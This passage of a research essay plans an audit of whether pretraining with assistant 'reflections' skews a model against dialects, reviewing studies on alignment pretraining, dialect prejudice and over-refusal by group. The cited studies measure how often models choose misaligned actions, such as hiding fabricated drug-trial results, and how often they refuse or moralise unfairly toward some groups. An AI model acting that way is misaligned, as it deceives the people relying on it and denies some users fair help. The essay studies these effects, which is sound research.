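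Minder and colleagues tested their 3-billion-parameter models on a public set of moral dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep access to it. The model trained with reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the model without reflections, although nothing in its training targeted these dilemmas.

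The two models trained on annotated text from the start also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other three ranked learning and creativity highest. To check whether these rankings fitted the constitution, the team had a language model sort the values into three tiers by how strongly the constitution supports them. For pairs of values in different tiers, the two models' rankings matched the tier order 75% and 65% of the time, compared with 28% to 32% for the other models. With only 16 values, none of these figures differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance, so the change in choices is better evidence than the change in ranking.

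A third test traced particular lessons back to pretraining. The team removed every post-training conversation that cited a given article of the constitution, then asked the finished model questions that would normally call for that article. Across five articles, the model trained on annotated data from the start still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate. The model trained without reflections never did, so the citations must have come from the reflections. The exception was article 6.2, which the annotated-data model never cited and the reflections rarely cite. This suggests that a lesson can appear too rarely in the reflections to persist.

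*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found large effects from a different kind of added text. The study pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models, some of them on data that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action on 45% of test questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents in which the AI behaves well. The documents covered the same scenarios as those questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions with no matching documents. Post-training narrowed the difference but did not remove it. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without the documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on the good-behavior documents did so 9% of the time.

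Documents about badly behaved AI had much less effect. They raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the matching questions and left it at 40% on the others. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the ordinary one. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that unwanted lessons don't always spread. But those documents were stories about other AI systems, whereas a reflection is written in the voice the assistant will later use.

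Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used far less text. They trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 76.8% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with a similar message scored 40.4%. Although the documents never mentioned humans, a model trained on such documents also became more compassionate towards people than a control model trained on documents about urban density. If values spread this way, a model that learns from comments to disapprove of one group's speech might extend that disapproval to groups the comments never mention.

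The original comparison was uneven, since the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers in the other dataset. The effect also didn't last through ordinary training on 5,000 unrelated examples, after which the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. Minder and colleagues' models, by contrast, kept their advantage in the dilemmas after training on 60,000 chemistry examples. This may be because their training data included the reflections from the start of pretraining, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a finished chat model on their documents.

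### Where a skew would appear

The rest of a document does not depend on the reflection in it. An unfair comment on a harmless post in African American English therefore directly teaches the model what the assistant says after such text, but not how such text continues. The comment could still affect how the model continues the post, because the same parameters produce both predictions, but that effect should be weaker.

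A chat has the same structure as an annotated document, with the user's words first, then the assistant token, then the assistant's reply. An auditor should therefore concentrate on what the assistant says after text in a dialect or about a group, and treat how the model continues such text as a secondary measure. The priorities would differ for the tags Korbak and colleagues used, because each tag comes before the sentence it labels. If sentences in a dialect often carried the "bad" tag, a model prompted with the "good" tag would tend to avoid the dialect.

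The auditor also needs to test the model before and after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the model trained with reflections from the start chose the risky action in the dilemmas only 2.8 points less often than the model trained without them. The difference reached 18.2 points after post-training on answers in the persona's style, but most of it was absent after post-training on ordinary answers. A skew could likewise stay hidden until post-training connects the assistant to the persona. The pretrained models received the dilemmas as plain text, which may not have called up the persona. Adding the assistant token after a passage and reading the reflection the model writes would be a more direct test.

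The main signs of a skew need different test material.

| Sign | Test material | Evidence of a skew |
|---|---|---|
| Extra moral remarks | Harmless passages in two dialects | The assistant finds fault with one version more often |
| Different articles cited | The same passages | One version gets more citations of, say, the article on tone |
| Over-refusal | Harmless questions that name different groups | More refusals or warnings for some groups |
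| Silence about harm | Equally cruel insults aimed at different groups | The assistant objects less often for some groups |

The coding scheme for training comments also works for the assistant's remarks, but over-refusal needs a new measurement. Minder and colleagues found similar refusal rates on harmless prompts across their models, but they averaged over two public prompt sets and didn't report the rates by group. A model could refuse more questions about gay people and fewer about chemistry without changing the average.

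Another option is to measure whether the model represents a neutral passage internally as a moral matter. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, recorded the activity inside 14 models as they read descriptions of moral violations and of mere breaches of convention. The average difference between the two gives a direction v in the model's internal space. For a new text with internal activity h, the score

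s = v · h

is higher when the model's activity is more like its activity on moral violations. They found that these directions emerge in pretraining, that post-training changes some of them, and that pushing a model's activity along them shifts its moral judgements. An auditor could compare s for two versions of a harmless post. The directions would first need checking on the smaller models that Minder and colleagues trained, because Yu and colleagues studied models with at least 7 billion parameters. A higher score would also be only a warning sign until the assistant's answers differed too.

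### What earlier tests of filtering and dialect found

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, showed early on that efforts to reduce toxicity can make a model worse at handling some people's language. They applied four methods to GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. One trained the model further on harmless comments, and the others used a classifier or a second language model to steer or select its output. They measured the effect with perplexity,

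perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token),

which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. With another method, perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English before detoxification and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Crowd workers also found that the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject after a prompt in African American English.

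Xu and colleagues blamed toxicity labels that correlate with dialect and identity words. Their explanation is plausible, given other research on such labels, but they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Their perplexity results concern how a model continues text, so they are a closer parallel to tagging than to reflections.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, turned to how models judge speakers. They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners rate the same message in different dialects. The model reads a tweet in African American English or a translation into standard English, inside a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be". The researchers then compare the probabilities of words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". One common score for a word is

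q = log p(word | dialect version) − log p(word | standard version),

so a positive q for "lazy" means that the dialect makes the model more likely to use that word.

The 12 models Hofmann and colleagues tested associated African American English with strongly negative traits. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time for the dialect and 62.1% for standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. But when asked about African Americans by name, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive associations. An auditor who asks a model for its opinion of a group could therefore miss a prejudice that appears when someone writes in the dialect.

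Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggested that training on human feedback improves what a model says about a named group but does little to change its reaction to the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues think the prejudice comes from web text, including parodies of the dialect, though they didn't trace it to particular documents. A model trained without any reflections may therefore already have a bias.

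More recently, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* extended the comparison to other settings and added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Pidgin fared even worse overall than African American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than the American standard when the speaker was a prospective tenant but worse when the relationship was closer. Testing a dialect in only one situation could therefore be misleading.

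Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested the effects of naming an identity and writing in a dialect separately. They gave two open models the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and collected over 24,000 responses. Refusals rose when the user claimed to be a Black man but fell almost to zero when the request was in African American English or Singaporean English. The dialect requests also got more negative content. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply penalised dialects, so a test should include both named groups and dialects. The size of the effect is uncertain because each dialect appeared in only one instruction. One of these opens with "Yo", and the models may have been reacting to its casual tone.

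*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that, even after a passage in African American English, standard English continuations were more predictable than dialect ones for all six models it tested. When the models were asked to choose between two continuations, most still chose the standard one, but Gemma-3 chose the dialect one 63.4% of the time. If a model trained on annotated documents drifts into standard English, the annotation may therefore not be the cause. To find out, the auditor has to compare it with a model trained in the same way without reflections.

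### Making fair pairs of passages

Several of these studies used tweets in African American English that crowd workers had translated into standard English. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found that the translations are also more formal than the originals, because the instructions asked workers to correct punctuation, remove emoticons and spell out acronyms. Workers also removed swearing they should have kept. In over 10% of the pairs, the original has more swear words than the translation.

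Some of the measured prejudice could thus be a reaction to swearing or informality. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Hofmann and colleagues got broadly consistent results with unpaired, untranslated tweets. Their tests with Appalachian English and noisy text also gave reason to doubt that models simply dislike any departure from standard English. But the flaw would be serious in a test of moral commentary, because the constitution has an article on vulgar language. An assistant could comment on swearing that appears in only one version without any bias against the dialect.

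The pairs should therefore have the same swearing, punctuation and level of formality. Speakers of the dialect should write or check them, and confirm that both versions are harmless and mean the same thing. A third version in casual mainstream English would show how much of a gap comes from informality. For groups mentioned in a text, the auditor can change only the group's name, as long as the sentence stays equally natural and harmless. Some swaps fail this test. For example, a joke that a gay man makes about gay men can become an insult when he makes it about another group.

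The assistant should see one version at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds more bias when both versions are rated together than when each is rated separately. Showing one version at a time is closer to training, where each reflection follows a single document, and to most conversations.

### An experiment that compares selection rules

A convincing experiment would train several models that differ only in which documents carry comments. They would share the corpus, document order, generator, total number of comments and post-training. When two rules select the same document, it would get the same comment at the same place. Minder and colleagues trained their main models on the same batches of documents in the same order, so this degree of control is feasible.

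Five versions would be enough:

- no reflections
- the usual threshold plus a benign sample
- the same number of documents chosen at random
- the threshold after people who know the dialect have removed wrong flags from a known set of documents
- a deliberate skew, to check that the test can detect one

The last version needs care, since nobody should train a model to disapprove of real people's speech. Researchers could instead attach mildly disapproving comments to posts in a style that belongs to no particular community, such as writing "&" for "and". Varying the number of these posts, say from 5,000 to 500,000, would show how many unfair comments it takes to change a model's behaviour. If even the largest number has no effect, finding no gap for a dialect is very weak evidence that the skew didn't reach the model's values.

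For the fourth version, the researchers need a set of dialect documents large enough to have an effect and reliable enough for people to check. They could collect texts from consenting writers and add the same texts to every version of the corpus. This would make the corpus less realistic but give the selection rules dialect documents to choose from. The test passages must come from other writers, or the model might recognise an author instead of a dialect.

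An easier first step would use the trained models that Minder and colleagues have released. Anyone could give the same pairs of passages to the model trained without reflections and the one trained on annotated text from the start. A larger dialect gap in the second model would be a reason to run the full experiment. It wouldn't show that the selecting classifier caused the gap, because the two models also differ in whether they learned from the generator's comments at all.

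### How many passages and training runs

Suppose the assistant finds fault with 10% of harmless passages in standard English and 13% in a dialect. With separate, unpaired passages in each condition, the number needed per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 10% and 13% the result is about 1,770 passages per condition.

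A paired test needs fewer passages because the two versions in each pair share a topic and the assistant will often treat them alike. If the assistant finds fault with only the dialect version in 5% of pairs and only the standard version in 2%, the gap is still 3 points, but about 610 pairs are enough to detect it.

However, the experiment has to test whether the gap is larger under one selection rule than under another, which is harder. If the gap is 3 points with the threshold and zero with random selection, and each model treats the versions differently in 7% of pairs, the researchers need about 1,200 pairs.

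More passages can't make up for too few training runs. Two runs with the same data can end differently because of the random seed, which sets the starting values. Nobody has published how much a dialect gap varies between runs. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, detecting a 3-point difference between two rules takes about six runs per rule. If the standard deviation is 3 points, it takes about 17. Using the same seeds for every rule may reduce the number of runs needed, and a small pilot could estimate the variation.

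Training each of the five versions six times would require 30 runs. These would take about 24,000 GPU-hours with Minder and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model, plus the time to write the comments, or about 189,000 with their 3-billion-parameter model. A sensible compromise would be to train all five versions at the smaller size and only the threshold and random versions at the larger one. The 12 larger runs would take about 76,000 GPU-hours.

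The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, such as the share of harmless passages with which the assistant finds fault. Small models may give vague answers, so a second measure could use probabilities instead of written text. For a fixed comment F that finds fault and a fixed comment N that finds nothing wrong, the measure is

D = [log p(F | dialect) − log p(N | dialect)] − [log p(F | standard) − log p(N | standard)].

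A positive D means the dialect moves the assistant towards finding fault. Using several wordings of F and N would make the result less dependent on any one phrase.

### Ruling out other explanations

A model that judges a dialect harshly could have learned to do so in several ways. The comparisons below separate them.

| Possible source | What to compare | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | The version without reflections and the others | A similar gap in all of them |
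| The generator | Random selection and no reflections | A larger gap with random selection |
| The selecting classifier | Threshold selection, random selection and corrected flags | The largest gap with the threshold, and a smaller one once wrong flags are gone |
| Post-training | Each version before and after | A gap that appears or grows in every version afterwards |

The choice of generator, rather than the selection rule, could plausibly explain a skew in the model's values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used identical templates with three different document-writing models, and the models trained on the resulting documents scored between 37.3% and 46.7% on their animal-welfare test. They trained only one model per generator, so part of that range may be chance. Still, it is risky to attribute an effect to the selection rule after using only one generator. Repeating the threshold and random versions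 with a second generator would show whether the effect of selection depends on which model writes the comments.

The effect of wrongly flagging dialect documents probably depends on what the added comments say, because biases in the classifier and the generator multiply. Researchers could test this by replacing the comments on those documents with ones that speakers of the dialect have approved, while leaving the selection unchanged. If the skew in the model's values disappears, better comments would be enough to fix the problem.

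The effect of post-training is harder to separate because Minder and colleagues' generator also wrote the answers for that stage, so its bias could enter at both stages. Using ordinary answers instead would remove the generator's bias from post-training, but it would also weaken the link to the persona and might hide a skew from pretraining. A better control would have another model write the post-training answers from the same constitution and in the same style.

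### Why the experiment might find no effect

In Minder and colleagues' smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters, reflections lowered the rate of risky choices by only 2.2 points and didn't change the ranking of values. A dialect gap might also need a larger model before it shows in dilemmas or general judgements. But the smaller models did follow the constitution better with reflections, and their training included writing reflections, so an effect at that size is most likely to appear in the comments they write about test passages.

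There may also be too few unwarranted comments to affect the model's values. The earlier estimate was that 5,000 to 60,000 documents in African American English might carry them. At an average of 53 tokens each, even 60,000 comments contain about 3.2 million tokens, or 0.0006% of the training text. The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues used made up about 1% of their training text. Most of the unwarranted comments may also be mild, since the generator's instructions discourage moralising.

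However, it may be better to compare the unfair comments with the other comments on text in the same dialect than with the whole corpus. The model learns how the assistant responds to a dialect mainly from those comments, and there are few fair ones to outweigh the unfair ones. Brazilek and Tidmarsh changed a model's answers with only about 3,000 documents, although those documents were long, repeated one message and came at the end of training. The deliberate-skew version would help settle which comparison is right, because it measures how the effect grows with the number of comments.

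Post-training could also hide or erase a difference. It dampened the effects that Tice and colleagues found, and ordinary examples erased the advantage in the compassion study. If raw web text has already given every model a strong prejudice, a few thousand comments may add nothing measurable.

Researchers who find no gap should therefore report how large a gap they can rule out. With 1,770 unpaired passages per condition and a 10% rate of fault-finding in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 percentage points, before allowing for variation between training runs. This test could easily miss a gap in an assistant that criticised 10% of harmless posts in standard English and 11.5% in a dialect. A null result with small models would also be weak evidence about much larger ones, because the effect of reflections on risky choices grew from 2 points at the smaller of the two sizes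 that Minder and colleagues trained to 18 points at the larger.
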